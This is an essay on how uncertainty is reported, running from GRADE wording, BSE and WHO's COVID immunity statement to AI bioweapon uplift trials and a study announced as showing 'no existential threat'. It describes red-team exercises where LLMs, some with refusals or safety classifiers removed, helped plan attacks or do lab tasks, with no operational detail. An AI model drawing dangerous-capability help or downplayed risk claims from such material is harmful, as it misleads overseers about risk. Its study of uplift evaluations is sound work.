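The first three sentences all report an estimate close to zero and differ in how much readers should trust it. The "very uncertain" sentence is for an estimate of any size, because at that level of certainty the estimate means little.

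Under these rules, if the trial with 10,000 patients in each group was well run and reviewers accepted the two-point threshold, they would write that the drug "results in little to no difference" in deaths. They would not use any version of "little to no difference" for the trial with 100 in each group, because its best estimate is a six-point fall in deaths. If they rated their certainty as low, they would write that the drug "may reduce" deaths, which describes the evidence better than "no significant difference" does.

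In a similar example from Santesso and colleagues, patients rate their quality of life from 1 to 10, and an increase of one point is important. If a treatment raises the average by 1.5 points, with an interval from −1.2 to 4.2, and the certainty is low, reviewers should write that it "may increase quality of life". If the increase is 0.3 points, with an interval from −1.8 to 2.3, they should write that it "may have little to no effect".

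That last sentence is the weak point of the system. The interval extends well beyond one point in both directions, so the treatment could be clearly helpful or clearly harmful. A reader with no prior opinion who considered only chance error should give an important effect in one direction or the other a probability of about 36%. Santesso and colleagues base the wording on the best estimate because the width of the interval already counts towards the certainty rating. But this leaves only the word "may" to express the uncertainty, and some respondents to their survey complained that "may" could also mean "may not". Reviewers could avoid the problem by adding "but an important benefit or harm is still possible".

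That survey tested whether people found the sentences acceptable, not whether they understood them. Santesso and colleagues report the answers of 91 people outside the project, and most of the people who took the survey were specialists in review methods. 20% of them found "little to no difference" unacceptable, and between 35% and 40% found "does not reduce" unacceptable. Many commented that nobody should write "does not" about a result merely close to zero, but the final list still allows it. The list also keeps "the evidence suggests" for low certainty, although 57% had rejected "suggests".

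*Alternative Presentations of Overall and Statistical Uncertainty for Adults' Understanding* (2025) reports two randomised trials, in Norway and the United States, in which adults read about a study of whether wearing glasses reduces the chance of catching COVID-19. Some versions described the uncertainty in plain language, some used GRADE's language, and some did not state it explicitly. The trials tested whether readers would agree that "not enough is known to be sure".

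Plain language roughly doubled the odds of agreeing (odds ratio 2.05, 95% interval 1.17 to 3.57), but all of the improvement came from the American trial, where the ratio was 3.86, compared with 1.02 in Norway. GRADE's language had an odds ratio of 1.34 (95% interval 0.79 to 2.28). If half of readers would have agreed without any explicit statement, that interval corresponds to between 44% and 70% agreeing after reading the GRADE version. The result is compatible with no improvement and with a large one, so it doesn't show that GRADE's wording fails to help readers. In GRADE's own terms, the wording may improve understanding.

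### BSE: a warning in the next sentence

A standard sentence cannot stop officials from quoting only the part they find reassuring. In 1986 British vets identified bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE, or mad cow disease), a fatal brain disease of cattle. The government sought advice from a working party of scientists led by the zoologist Sir Richard Southwood. In February 1989 they reported that it was "most unlikely" that BSE would have any implications for human health, but immediately added that if they were wrong, the implications would be "extremely serious".

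The working party's judgement relied mostly on a base rate. Sheep had suffered from a similar disease, scrapie, for more than two centuries without any sign that people caught it, and the working party expected BSE to behave the same way. It had almost no direct evidence. Related human diseases can take a decade or more to cause symptoms, so a search for human cases in 1989 would probably have found none even if many people were already infected. The working party knew this and wrote that complete reassurance might be a decade or more away.

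Over the next few years, officials repeatedly told the public that beef was safe and that there was no evidence BSE could infect people. In March 1996 the government announced that BSE was the most likely cause of a new form of Creutzfeldt–Jakob disease, a fatal human brain disease. The new form has since killed 178 people in the United Kingdom.

In October 2000, a public inquiry under Lord Phillips reported that officials had for years cited the Southwood report as if it were a firm scientific finding that the risk was remote, and had lost sight of the warning. The inquiry concluded that officials sincerely thought the risk was remote, and that they campaigned to reassure the public because they feared an alarmist overreaction. It did not accuse the government of lying. The Independent's *Public misled over BSE* quotes the inquiry's view that "in their heart of hearts they felt that it would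 never happen", a belief shared even by many who could see that the risk existed. The inquiry also found that expert committees had repeatedly watered down their assessments for fear of alarming people, and advised them not to.

The Southwood warning was in the main text, directly after the reassurance, rather than in a footnote like the crucial limit in the 2007 estimate on Iran, but people still lost sight of it. One reason may be that "most unlikely" was easy to repeat on its own, while "if we are wrong, the implications would be extremely serious" gave officials no action to take. The working party could have written, "We think BSE is unlikely to infect people, but nobody could have seen a human case yet, so the government should keep the riskiest tissues out of all food now." It did recommend keeping some offal out of baby food, and the government extended a ban to everyone's food later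 in 1989. But ministers presented the wider ban as going beyond what the science required, which gave slaughterhouses less reason to follow it carefully.

"Remote" may also have been a fair description of the probability in 1989. But even a 1% chance that beef was infecting people would have justified expensive precautions in a country where more than 50 million people might eat it. Officials treated the low probability as if it were enough to decide what to do.

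### The WHO and immunity to COVID-19

In April 2020, the World Health Organization (WHO) sounded more pessimistic about immunity to the coronavirus than it was. Some governments were considering "immunity passports", which would let people travel or return to work if a blood test found antibodies to the virus. WHO's scientific brief of 24 April, *"Immunity passports" in the context of COVID-19*, stated in its summary that there was "currently no evidence" that people who had recovered and had antibodies "are protected from a second infection".

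According to UN News (2020), the WHO brief also explained that "no study has evaluated" whether antibodies protect people against catching the virus again. But a reader who saw only "no evidence" could easily think that researchers had looked for immunity and failed to find it.

WHO posted a clarification on Twitter the next day, after its first posts had "caused some concern". It said it expected most infected people to develop antibodies that would give them "some level of protection", but that scientists did not yet know how much or for how long. No new study had appeared overnight, yet this was close to the opposite of what many people had understood from the first posts, which had left out WHO's expectation.

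The first impression persisted after the correction, in headlines that accurately reflected the brief. Just after midnight on 26 April, The Independent published an article headlined "'No evidence' recovered patients are immune to re-infection, warns WHO" (Woodward, 2020). A day later, the medical news site Healio (2020) was still reporting that there was no evidence to date that antibodies protected people.

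WHO had good reasons to oppose the passports. It warned that people who thought they were immune might ignore public health advice, and that the antibody tests needed further checking. If 5% of a population has had the virus, and a test is right for 95% of people who have had it and 95% of those who haven't, half of all positive results are false. Passports could therefore have been a bad idea even if infection gave perfect immunity, and WHO could have argued against them without casting doubt on immunity. It could have written, "We expect most people who recover to have some protection, but nobody knows how much or for how long, and the tests are not yet reliable enough for a passport."

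WHO's expectation turned out to be right. In 2021 the SIREN study of hospital staff in England reported that, over about seven months, people with an earlier infection had an 84% lower risk of catching the virus than people without one.

### Alexander's case against "no evidence"

Statements like WHO's led the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander to argue, in *The Phrase "No Evidence" Is A Red Flag For Bad Science Communication* (2021), that journalists and scientists should stop using the phrase "no evidence". He complains that it has two nearly opposite meanings. Sometimes it means a claim is plausible and probably true but nobody has checked, as with early headlines about whether the coronavirus spread between people. At other times it means a claim is false, as in "No Evidence That 45,000 People Died Of Vaccine-Related Complications". Readers who have seen several statements of the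 first kind overturned within a month have little reason to believe one of the second kind.

Alexander's examples do not show how often this happens. He begins with headlines about claims that later proved true or at least plausible, and does not count the many "no evidence" headlines about false claims. But his argument rests only on the phrase being ambiguous, and the WHO case shows that this ambiguity can mislead people even when the statement is accurate.

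GRADE's sentences resolve the ambiguity he describes, because readers are unlikely to confuse one with the other. "The evidence is very uncertain" fits a treatment that nobody has properly tested, and "results in little to no difference" fits one that good trials have shown to have little or no effect.

GRADE's wording doesn't solve Alexander's deeper problem, which is that people also know things from outside the studies. He asks whether there is "no evidence" that King Henry VIII had a spleen. Nobody has published a study showing this, but Henry obviously had a spleen, because people do. Homeopathy is the reverse case. Alexander can point to some ninety peer-reviewed studies in its favour, but he thinks physics and chemistry make it so implausible that the studies must be flawed. GRADE rates the evidence from studies and has no separate step for judging how plausible the claim was beforehand.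 If WHO had used GRADE's wording in April 2020, it would have written that the evidence was very uncertain about the effect of past infection on reinfection. That is better than "no evidence", but it still omits the protection that WHO expected. When the prior is strong, writers should state it beside the rating, as WHO did in its clarification.

Alexander suggests writing "no evidence either way" if nobody has investigated a claim, and "scientists: snake oil doesn't work" if experts think it false. He says it is best to explain why some people believe the claim and what is wrong with their reasons. Adding "either way" is an easy improvement that other writers should adopt, though it would have been misleading about immunity, where there was good reason to expect protection.

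*Glycyrrhizic Acid Class Compounds in Immune Checkpoint Inhibitor Therapy* (2026) reviews whether substances from liquorice could protect cancer patients from the side effects of treatment. It distinguishes between studies its search did not find, results that a known study did not report, and measurements that nobody has made yet. It also dates its claims that studies are missing, so a reader can refute one by finding a single paper published before 24 September 2026.

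In *Addendum To "No Evidence" Post*, Alexander compares a "no evidence" headline with a forecast. The *Financial Times* had used the phrase after one study failed to find that a new coronavirus variant was less lethal. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the probability that the variant was less lethal fell from 72% to 63% when the study came out, then rose to 80%. By Bayes' rule, the first drop is about right for a study with a one-in-three chance of detecting lower lethality if it was real and no chance of a false alarm. Readers could not tell from the headline whether the study was that weak or had almost settled the question. The phrase "no significant difference" leaves the same uncertainty when it is used to report a trial of whether AI models help novices with laboratory biology.

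## Trials of AI help with biological weapons: from "no significant difference" to "no risk"

*Uplift* is how much access to an AI model improves a person's performance on a task. To measure it, researchers ask two groups to attempt the same task, one with the model and one without. Both groups usually have the internet, because anyone planning an attack already has search engines, and one group also has a large language model (LLM, the technology behind chatbots).

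Three studies of this kind have shaped the debate about AI and biological weapons, and each reported no significant difference in its main result. The research institute RAND and the AI developer OpenAI each published one in January 2024. Both studies tested 2023 models that developers replaced long ago, so their results are out of date. The third study, published in February 2026, had 153 novices work in a real laboratory.

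### Twelve teams at RAND

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) describes a red-team exercise, in which researchers play the part of attackers. Twelve teams of three had seven weeks to plan a biological attack in one of four fictional scenarios. In each scenario, one team had only the internet and two teams also had an LLM. Eight experts in biology or security scored the plans for feasibility on a scale from 1 to 9, and RAND combined the scores into a measure of "viability".

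Plans by teams with an LLM scored 3.30 on average, and plans by the other teams scored 3.52. The difference of 0.22 points was not significant (p = 0.64). The twelve scores imply a 95% confidence interval from about 1.2 points worse with an LLM to 0.8 points better. Even a gain of 0.8 would have left the average plan with multiple flaws, so the exercise is fairly good evidence that these LLMs did not turn bad plans into workable ones. It is weaker evidence against a modest improvement, because even if LLMs raised scores by a full point, an exercise with twelve teams whose scores varied this much would produce a significant result only about half the time.

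Mouton and colleagues reported other limits. One LLM refused so many questions that its teams went back to Google. The make-up of a team seemed to matter more than access to an LLM. An extra team of LLM specialists got the highest score, which Mouton and colleagues attributed to careful reading of scientific papers rather than to the model. They also wrote that their teams might have lacked the expertise to imitate real attackers, and that the study's design might have prevented a viable plan. Either problem could produce "a null result regardless of the existence of an LLM threat capability". This warning that the trial might have had no power to detect a threat comes well after the key findings on the first page.

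### RAND's wordings

RAND described the result in several ways. The table takes its wording from the report, RAND's web abstract, a headline quoted by the technology site DailyAI, and RAND's newsletter *Does AI Increase the Operational Risk of Biological Attacks?* (2024).

| Where it appeared | Wording |
|---|---|
| Report, key findings | "no statistically significant difference in the viability of plans" |
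| Report, key findings | Attack planning "currently lies beyond their capability frontier" |
| Web abstract | LLMs "did not measurably change the risk" |
| News release headline | AI "Does Not Meaningfully Increase Risk" of an attack |
| Newsletter | LLMs "do not increase the operational risk" of an attack |

The first row compares scores, but the last makes a confident negative claim about attacks. RAND had scored only written plans, which are one part of an attack, and had tested only two unnamed LLMs from the summer of 2023. "Did not measurably change" is the best of the short versions because it refers to a measurement, although nobody had measured the risk of an attack. Walsh (2024), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, also thought the conclusion published with RAND's press release might overstate the results, because the exercise tested only the ability to write a plan.

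DailyAI told readers that ChatGPT wouldn't tell them anything they couldn't already Google. It also printed a caveat from Mouton that future LLMs might close the knowledge gap even if today's could not, and RAND's newsletter had a similar one. Both caveats are about later models, so a reader would still have thought RAND had settled the question for existing ones.

The comparison with Google also leaves out the possible uplift from an LLM that provides no new information but keeps people from giving up. Jasper Götting, a researcher at the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, says in Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* that there is a "pretty stark qualitative difference" between getting all the information in one answer and having to search for the pieces.

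RAND could have written, "Teams with a 2023 chatbot did not write clearly better attack plans than teams with only the internet, but we tested too few teams to detect a modest improvement." This sentence is barely longer than the headline and the caveat combined.

### "At most a mild uplift"

A week later, OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) reported a larger study. OpenAI recruited 50 biologists with PhDs and 50 people with at least one university biology course. Everyone could use the internet, and a randomly chosen half of each group could also use GPT-4. Each person spent up to five hours on five written research tasks, which graders marked without knowing who had used the model.

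On a 10-point scale for accuracy, experts with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher than experts without it, and students with GPT-4 scored 0.25 points higher than students without it. Expertise may not explain the gap, because the experts had a special version of GPT-4 that did not refuse dangerous questions, while the students had the ordinary one. OpenAI reported that neither gain was statistically significant and summarised the result as "at most a mild uplift".

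"At most" is the wrong phrase because 0.88 was OpenAI's best estimate of the experts' gain, and the true gain could have been larger. If that estimate had only just reached significance on the one-sided test OpenAI used, its 95% confidence interval would have extended to about 1.9 points. OpenAI wrote that with 100 participants it could detect only very large effects.

The result's significance depended on a statistical correction. A researcher who runs many tests will find some "significant" results by chance, and the Bonferroni correction guards against this by dividing the usual 5% cut-off by the number of tests. With five measures, five tasks and two groups, for example, there are 50 tests and the cut-off falls to 0.1%. The correction reduces false alarms but makes real effects harder to detect. For an effect of half a standard deviation, with 25 people on each side, the stricter cut-off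 lowers the chance of a significant result from a little over a half to less than a tenth. In a footnote, OpenAI conceded that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if it had tested only that measure.

Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, argued that OpenAI should not have used the correction. It suits researchers who try many comparisons with no clear hypothesis, but this study had one obvious question, whether an LLM makes people more accurate. He is right about that question, and OpenAI should have put the result for total accuracy in its summary instead of a footnote.

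Some of Marcus's other arguments are weaker. He pointed out that experts with GPT-4 did better on all five tasks, and compared this to five coin tosses all coming up heads, which has a 1 in 32 chance. But the same people did all five tasks, so if the more able experts happened to get GPT-4, they would have raised the scores on every task. He also noted that four of 25 experts with GPT-4 passed a high threshold on one task, compared with one of 25 without it. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in GPT-4's favour about 17% of the time, and Marcus chose this example from several tasks, which is the practice the Bonferroni correction is meant to guard against.

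OpenAI does not appear to have replied to Marcus, but it had already conceded part of his case in its report. It warned that missing a real effect may be much worse than a false alarm when testing for dangerous abilities, and that standard methods are designed mainly to avoid false alarms. It also interpreted its results as showing that the unrestricted GPT-4 "may increase experts' ability to access information about biological threats". This is close to the wording GRADE recommends for low-certainty evidence, and would have been a better summary than "at most".

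News outlets drew opposite conclusions from the study. *GPT-4 Biothreat Risk is Low* reported that the model was no riskier than online search. DailyAI's *OpenAI says GPT-4 could help you make a bioweapon, maybe* (2024) took it as a reason for caution. The Independent's *ChatGPT creator building ‘early warning system’ for AI biological weapon* added in its headline that OpenAI "says it probably won't happen", although the study did not estimate the probability of an attack. A forum post was titled *OpenAI report also finds no effect of current LLMs on viability* of bioterrorism attacks, although OpenAI had found a positive effect that it could not distinguish from chance.

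### From "nascent" to "no immediate risk"

In *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2025) reviewed these studies and others. The lead author and two others work at Cohere, a company that develops LLMs, and most of the rest are at universities or research institutes. Their abstract describes existing research as nascent, often speculative, or limited in its methods and transparency. In the next sentence, they write that the literature suggests current LLMs and biological design tools "do not pose an immediate risk".

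Peppin and colleagues reviewed four studies of whether LLMs help people find information and plan an attack. One had no internet-only group. The others were RAND's, OpenAI's, and Anthropic's, which reported "minor uplift" from its Claude 3 model but gave few details. Peppin and colleagues wrote above their table that every study with an internet comparison had found a non-significant increase, but the table lists the significance of Anthropic's result as unclear. A few small studies with little power to detect an effect, two of which point towards some uplift, cannot support the claim that there is no immediate risk.

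Their better argument is that an attacker needs materials, equipment and laboratory skill as well as information. Peppin and colleagues cite estimates that only about 30,000 people in the world have the necessary skills and access. This is a positive reason to think that a chatbot alone would not lead to an attack. But they write that they knew of no empirical study of how access to information through LLMs affects the later steps. The scarcity of skilled people is also less reassuring if LLMs help skilled people most, a possibility that OpenAI's figures did not rule out.

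The word "current" was also misleading, because the final version of the review appeared in June 2025 but the RAND and OpenAI studies had tested models from 2023. That same month, Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI expected some successors of its o3 model to reach its "high" risk level for biology. The evidence therefore doesn't justify the step from "nascent" to "no immediate risk". Elsewhere in the paper, Peppin and colleagues report the absence of evidence fairly when they write that popular concerns are "not supported by the available scientific evidence". They could have added that the studies were too small to show that the concerns were wrong.

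The conclusion was stated even more strongly when others cited it. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) cites RAND, the review and a US government commission for the claim that AI models "do not meaningfully increase bioweapon risks" beyond existing sources "as of late 2024". According to Peppin and colleagues, the commission reached its conclusion in January 2024 and RAND's LLMs dated from summer 2023, so the claim makes the evidence seem about a year newer than it was. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) is more careful. It says the literature "at the time did not support" a significant increase, then reports a finding that recent LLMs can give significant guidance.

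RAND later published the opposite headline, *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*. In that paper, Brent and McKelvey (2025) give examples that they say show models are "already capable of guiding motivated users" to develop biological weapons. This doesn't contradict the 2024 exercise, because the models were newer and Brent and McKelvey asked a different question. But where RAND's earlier headline understated the risk, their title claims more risk than their examples can show. Examples of useful guidance show that a model has an ability, but to show uplift, researchers must also find out how far the same person would have got without the model.

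By August 2026, RAND had published a report with nine prevention strategies against a risk it considers potentially catastrophic but manageable, according to Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026). The 2024 headline no longer represents RAND's position.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

None of these studies tested whether people could do the practical work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The study randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, to use either LLMs and the internet (77 people) or the internet alone (76 people). Over eight weeks, participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions and try five tasks as often as they liked, but nobody taught them how to do the tasks. The tasks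 used harmless materials but stood in for steps someone would need to produce a virus.

The trial avoided several weaknesses of the earlier studies. Hong and colleagues registered their main outcome in advance, so it was clear from the start which test would count. The assessors did not know which group had produced each sample. The LLMs, from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, ran without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous requests.

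The main outcome was whether a person completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with LLMs did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without them (6.6%).

Hong and colleagues had expected far more people to succeed, 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the LLM group, which would have given the trial 90% power to detect the difference. Because only five people in the internet group succeeded, at least 13 in the LLM group would have had to succeed for the difference to be significant. If LLMs had doubled the success rate, about ten would have succeeded on average, so the trial would probably have missed the effect. Hong and colleagues calculate that, at the success rate they observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

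### Which sizes of uplift the trial excludes

People with LLMs were 0.79 times as likely to finish, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. In percentage points, their success rate was 1.4 lower, with an interval from 9.9 lower to 6.9 higher. To see what these figures exclude, suppose that exactly 6.6% of novices would succeed with the internet alone, and multiply that rate by different amounts of uplift:

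| Uplift from LLMs | Success rate with LLMs | Inside the interval for the ratio? | Inside the interval for the difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times | 9.2% (+2.6 points) | Yes | Yes |
| 2 times | 13.2% (+6.6 points) | Yes | Yes, barely |
| 2.5 times | 16.4% (+9.9 points) | Yes | No |
| 3 times | 19.7% (+13.2 points) | No | No |

The trial therefore excludes a tripling, by the usual 95% standard, but not a doubling. Only one of the two intervals excludes an uplift of 2.5 times, because the table treats the 6.6% success rate without LLMs as exact. With only five successes among 76 people, the true rate could be from about 3% to 14%. At 3%, multiplying by 2.5 would add less than five percentage points.

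Whether the data exclude the effect that Hong and colleagues planned for also depends on the scale. They expected an increase from 18.8% to 40.4% with LLMs. That difference of 21.6 percentage points is far outside the interval for the difference, but the corresponding ratio of 2.15 is inside the interval for the ratio. The statements "the trial ruled out the expected effect" and "the trial could not rule out the expected effect" could therefore both be correct.

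An uplift can lie inside the interval and still be improbable. If a reader thought beforehand that a doubling and no effect were equally likely, the estimate and its interval should lower her probability of a doubling to roughly 25%. If a doubling would justify new safeguards, a 25% chance of one may justify them too.

### Signs of modest help

Unlike the main result, the other results tended to favor people with LLMs, who had a higher success rate in four of the five tasks. The largest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with LLMs and 55.3% without (p = 0.059). The 95% interval for that difference runs from 1.8 percentage points lower with LLMs to 28.1 points higher. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the difference was statistically significant (79.7% with LLMs and 62.5% without). The LLM group also succeeded in this task about six days sooner on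 average.

Hong and colleagues did not correct these results for the number of tests because, they said, each task measures a separate skill. OpenAI did make this correction. Both choices are defensible, but readers comparing "not significant" in one study with "significant" in the other should know that the two used different rules.

Hong and colleagues also divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and 21 of them were reached by a larger share of the LLM group than of the control group. The steps are far from being independent tests, because someone who reaches a late step has usually passed the earlier ones. Using a statistical model that combined all five tasks, the researchers estimated that LLMs make success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They put the probability of any positive effect at 85.5%, and their interval implies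 about a one-in-eight chance that LLMs at least double the likelihood of success. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less trust than a planned one, but it uses far more of the data than a count of the nine successes would.

Participants' behaviour suggests why the help was limited. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single LLM. Two in five people in the LLM group never uploaded an image to a model, and participants who used LLMs more were not clearly more successful at growing cells. On one task, the models often recommended the wrong materials. Better models might not make that mistake, and more practised users might avoid some of the other problems.

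### Summaries of the laboratory trial

In their abstract, Hong and colleagues report "no significant difference" in the main outcome and then conclude that LLMs from mid-2025 "did not substantially increase" how often novices completed complex laboratory work, though people who had them did slightly better overall. The claim of no substantial increase is too strong unless a doubling does not count as substantial. In the discussion, they write that LLMs "did not improve" the main outcome, but add that the trial was underpowered and that the low number of successes limits what it can show. They also write that LLMs "did improve" performance in growing cells, although the difference in success rates among all participants narrowly missed significance.

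The dates in the title and abstract help keep readers from applying the result to newer models. The trial began with models such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, and participants had GPT-5 only for about the last two weeks. Developers have since replaced all of these. Hong and colleagues warn that their results may not be a suitable worst-case estimate, because models, tools and users will all improve. Summarizing the result as "AI does not help novices in the laboratory" would omit both the date and the uncertainty.

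Journalists had reason to consider people with more skill than novices. *Bio hazards*, a press feature that discusses the trial, reports that researchers still lack good data on whether AI helps people with some biology experience more than it helps beginners. Cassidy Nelson of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, is particularly concerned about people with some expertise. The trial's team wants to study "AI power users", who know how to get the most out of a model. Published experiments also haven't shown whether AI can help people make real pathogens, which may need different handling from harmless substitutes.

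A summary that kept the main uncertainty might read, "With LLMs from mid-2025, 4 of 77 novices completed the core tasks, compared with 5 of 76 without them. LLMs probably did not triple the success rate, but they could have doubled it or made no difference. We did not test experienced biologists."

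## The emergent-abilities study announced as "no existential threat"

RAND's news release turned a comparison of written plans into a claim about the risk of attacks. The University of Bath made a much larger leap in August 2024, when it announced a study of how language models answer short test questions under the title *AI poses no existential threat to humanity* (2024). TU Darmstadt announced the same study that month as *Independent, complex thinking not (yet) possible after all* (2024).

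The study is *Are Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models just In-Context Learning?* (2024), by Sheng Lu and colleagues. Iryna Gurevych of the Technical University of Darmstadt and Harish Tayyar Madabushi of Bath led it. Its results answer a real question about AI risk, but a much narrower one than whether AI could destroy humanity.

### What Lu and colleagues tested

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an *emergent ability* as one that larger models have and smaller models lack, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, a survey by Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), gives the example of three-digit addition. A model with 6 billion parameters got 1% of the sums right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%. People reasonably worried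 that an ability to plan or deceive might appear in the same way.

*In-context learning* is when a model uses a few worked examples in its prompt to do a task, without further training. In *Neither Stochastic Parroting nor AGI*, Bonial, Torgbi and Tayyar Madabushi (2025) gave a model the sums "1 + 3 = 5; 7 + 12 = 20; 8 + 3 =" and it answered 12, following the two examples' pattern of adding one to each total.

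Lu and colleagues suspected that earlier researchers had mistaken in-context learning for a series of separate new abilities. To test this, they varied whether the prompt contained examples and whether the model had gone through instruction tuning, which is extra training on tasks phrased as instructions. A "base" model has not had this training and has only learned to continue text.

The team tested 20 models from the GPT, T5, Falcon and LLaMA families on 22 tasks, according to heise online's news report *Study*. In one type of task, the model is given the order of five books on a shelf and must identify the leftmost. The models ranged from 60 million to 175 billion parameters, according to *Are emergent abilities in large language models*, a LessWrong summary of the 2023 preprint.

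Without examples, base models did barely better than guessing on all but two tasks. One exception was a quiz on Hindu mythology, which a model can pass from memory, and the other tested the grammar of nonsense words. According to the forum summary, only two of 14 tasks previously called emergent still showed emergence without examples. Base models could solve many more tasks when given examples.

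Instruction-tuned models could solve a range of tasks without examples, which looks more like independent reasoning. Lu and colleagues proposed that instruction tuning teaches a model to use an instruction the way a base model uses examples. They pointed out that instruction-tuned models without examples solved largely the same tasks as base models with examples.

### From the result to the headline

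To get from these experiments to Bath's title, a reader has to accept four claims, and the support weakens with each.

| Claim | Support from the experiments |
|---|---|
| In-context learning explains what these models can do on these tasks | Good for base models, weaker for instruction-tuned ones |
| There is no evidence that these models do complex reasoning without being told how | Good, but the tests could easily have missed it |
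| Language models will not gain this ability | Very little |
| AI poses no existential threat | None |

The evidence about base models is direct, because the same model failed without examples and succeeded with them. The explanation for instruction-tuned models is inferred from the overlap between the tasks they solve and the tasks base models solve with examples. That overlap can have other causes, such as some tasks being easier than others. Two students who learned algebra from different teachers will tend to get the same exam questions right for that reason.

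Bigoulaeva, Tayyar Madabushi and Gurevych (2025), in *The Inherent Limits of Pretrained LLMs*, followed this up by instruction-tuning 90 models. The tuned models' scores correlated significantly with those of their base models when the base models were given examples. This is good evidence that instruction tuning mostly draws on what a model already has. But any general reasoning a base model had learned from its original training data would also raise both scores. Bigoulaeva and colleagues write that it is still unclear exactly how models generalise from examples, so attributing an ability to in-context learning does not show whether the model reasons.

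It is true that the search found "no evidence" of complex independent reasoning in these models, but the search may have had little power to detect it. A base model given a bare question may fail because it can't do the task, or because it doesn't treat the text as a request for an answer. The same models' success with examples suggests that the second explanation is often at least partly right. A logic puzzle about five books would also reveal little about whether a model could carry out a plan over several days.

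The Bath announcement contains both versions of the claim. The university reported Tayyar Madabushi's view that the tests "clearly demonstrated the absence" of emergent complex reasoning. A few paragraphs later, it quoted Gurevych as saying that the emergence of complex thinking skills "is not supported by evidence". Gurevych described an absence of evidence, while Tayyar Madabushi's view is a confident claim that the ability is absent.

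### "Highly unlikely to gain complex reasoning skills"

The largest gap in the argument is between the models tested and later ones. The University of Bath wrote that as language models grow they will follow detailed prompts better, but are "highly unlikely to gain complex reasoning skills". No experiment on existing models can show this by itself. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 30% chance that language models will gain complex reasoning within five years, and that if they will, there is only a 10% chance that models of the GPT-3 generation would already have it. If a perfect test of those models found no complex reasoning, she should lower her 30% only to about 28%. To go much lower, she needs a theory of why later models will be like earlier ones.

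Lu and colleagues did have a theory that nothing unexpected should appear if every apparent new ability is in-context learning and in-context learning improves steadily with model size. One of them argued in the LessWrong discussion that the growth of in-context learning is "predictable" and so does not imply that unknowable abilities such as deception or planning will emerge.

But steady general improvement can still bring sudden success at particular tasks. Bonial and colleagues summarise the theory as in-context learning becoming more powerful with scale until it reaches "a critical point" where a model can solve a specific task. For someone watching for dangerous abilities, this is very close to what Wei and colleagues described. She may know that in-context learning will improve, but she can't tell from that which task models will be able to solve next.

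Researchers also dispute whether the jumps are an artefact of the scoring. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues found that progress in arithmetic looked smooth when they gave partial credit. Berti and colleagues object that this scoring was too generous. A model that answers 2724 when the sum is 9724 gets most of the credit, although it is wrong by 7,000. Berti and colleagues also cite a study in which jumps remained under two smoother measures. A model could learn to do something dangerous either gradually or suddenly, so the dispute is about how much warning people will get.

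According to heise online, the team assumed that its findings apply to every model that is prone to hallucination (fluent but false output) or that needs carefully written prompts. This would cover nearly all language models, including future ones. But these traits are a poor test of whether a model can reason, because people also misremember facts and work better from clear instructions, and they can still plan.

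### "AI", "existential" and "no"

Even if the forecast had been right and language models could never do complex reasoning unless someone told them how, Bath's title wouldn't follow, because somebody might tell them how. A developer could deliberately train a model to plan, or connect it to other software that does the planning. A malicious user could supply the harmful goal and the instructions. The intelligence explosion that AI Impacts considered in 2018 wouldn't require unprompted abilities either, since developers would be directing AI systems to improve AI. The title also refers to "AI", while the experiments covered only language models.

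Tayyar Madabushi (2025) acknowledged this last limit in a post for policymakers, *Large language models are not an existential threat to humanity*. He allowed that a completely different technology might one day pose an existential risk, but added that there was "currently no indication that this is likely or even possible". A study of language models could hardly have produced an indication either way. He still concluded that policy should focus on existing threats such as fake news "rather than on hypothetical future risks for which there is no evidence".

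The reassurance was already in the preprint. In the last sentence of the abstract, as quoted by a LessWrong commenter, Lu and colleagues wrote that they had found "no evidence for the emergence of reasoning abilities" and were "thus alleviating safety concerns". Bath's press office went further, calling language models "inherently controllable, predictable and safe" and adding that developers could keep deploying them "without safety concerns", apart from misuse.

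### The caveat and the coverage

Bath's announcement ends with a caution from Gurevych: "our results do not mean that AI is not a threat at all." People usually cite this sentence in the study's defence, but it doesn't correct the title. Gurevych then said that researchers should focus on other risks, such as fake news. A reader who got to the end would learn that AI could still cause smaller harms, but would have no reason to doubt that the existential question was settled. A caveat about the evidence would have been more useful. Neither university listed the models tested, though both mentioned ChatGPT.

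The news coverage followed the announcements closely. GZERO Media's *Is the existential threat of AI overblown?* reported that the study had found AI "doesn't actually pose an existential risk to humans", and suggested that "maybe now we can all take a breath and relax". New Atlas (2024) asked whether AI poses an existential threat and reported that, according to the researchers, "the answer is no". It mentioned fraud and fake news near the end. Tom's Guide titled its article *Don’t worry AI won’t kill off humanity*. DailyAI's *Study challenges the narrative of AI posing an ‘existential threat’* (2024) was more careful and limited the finding to "current" models.

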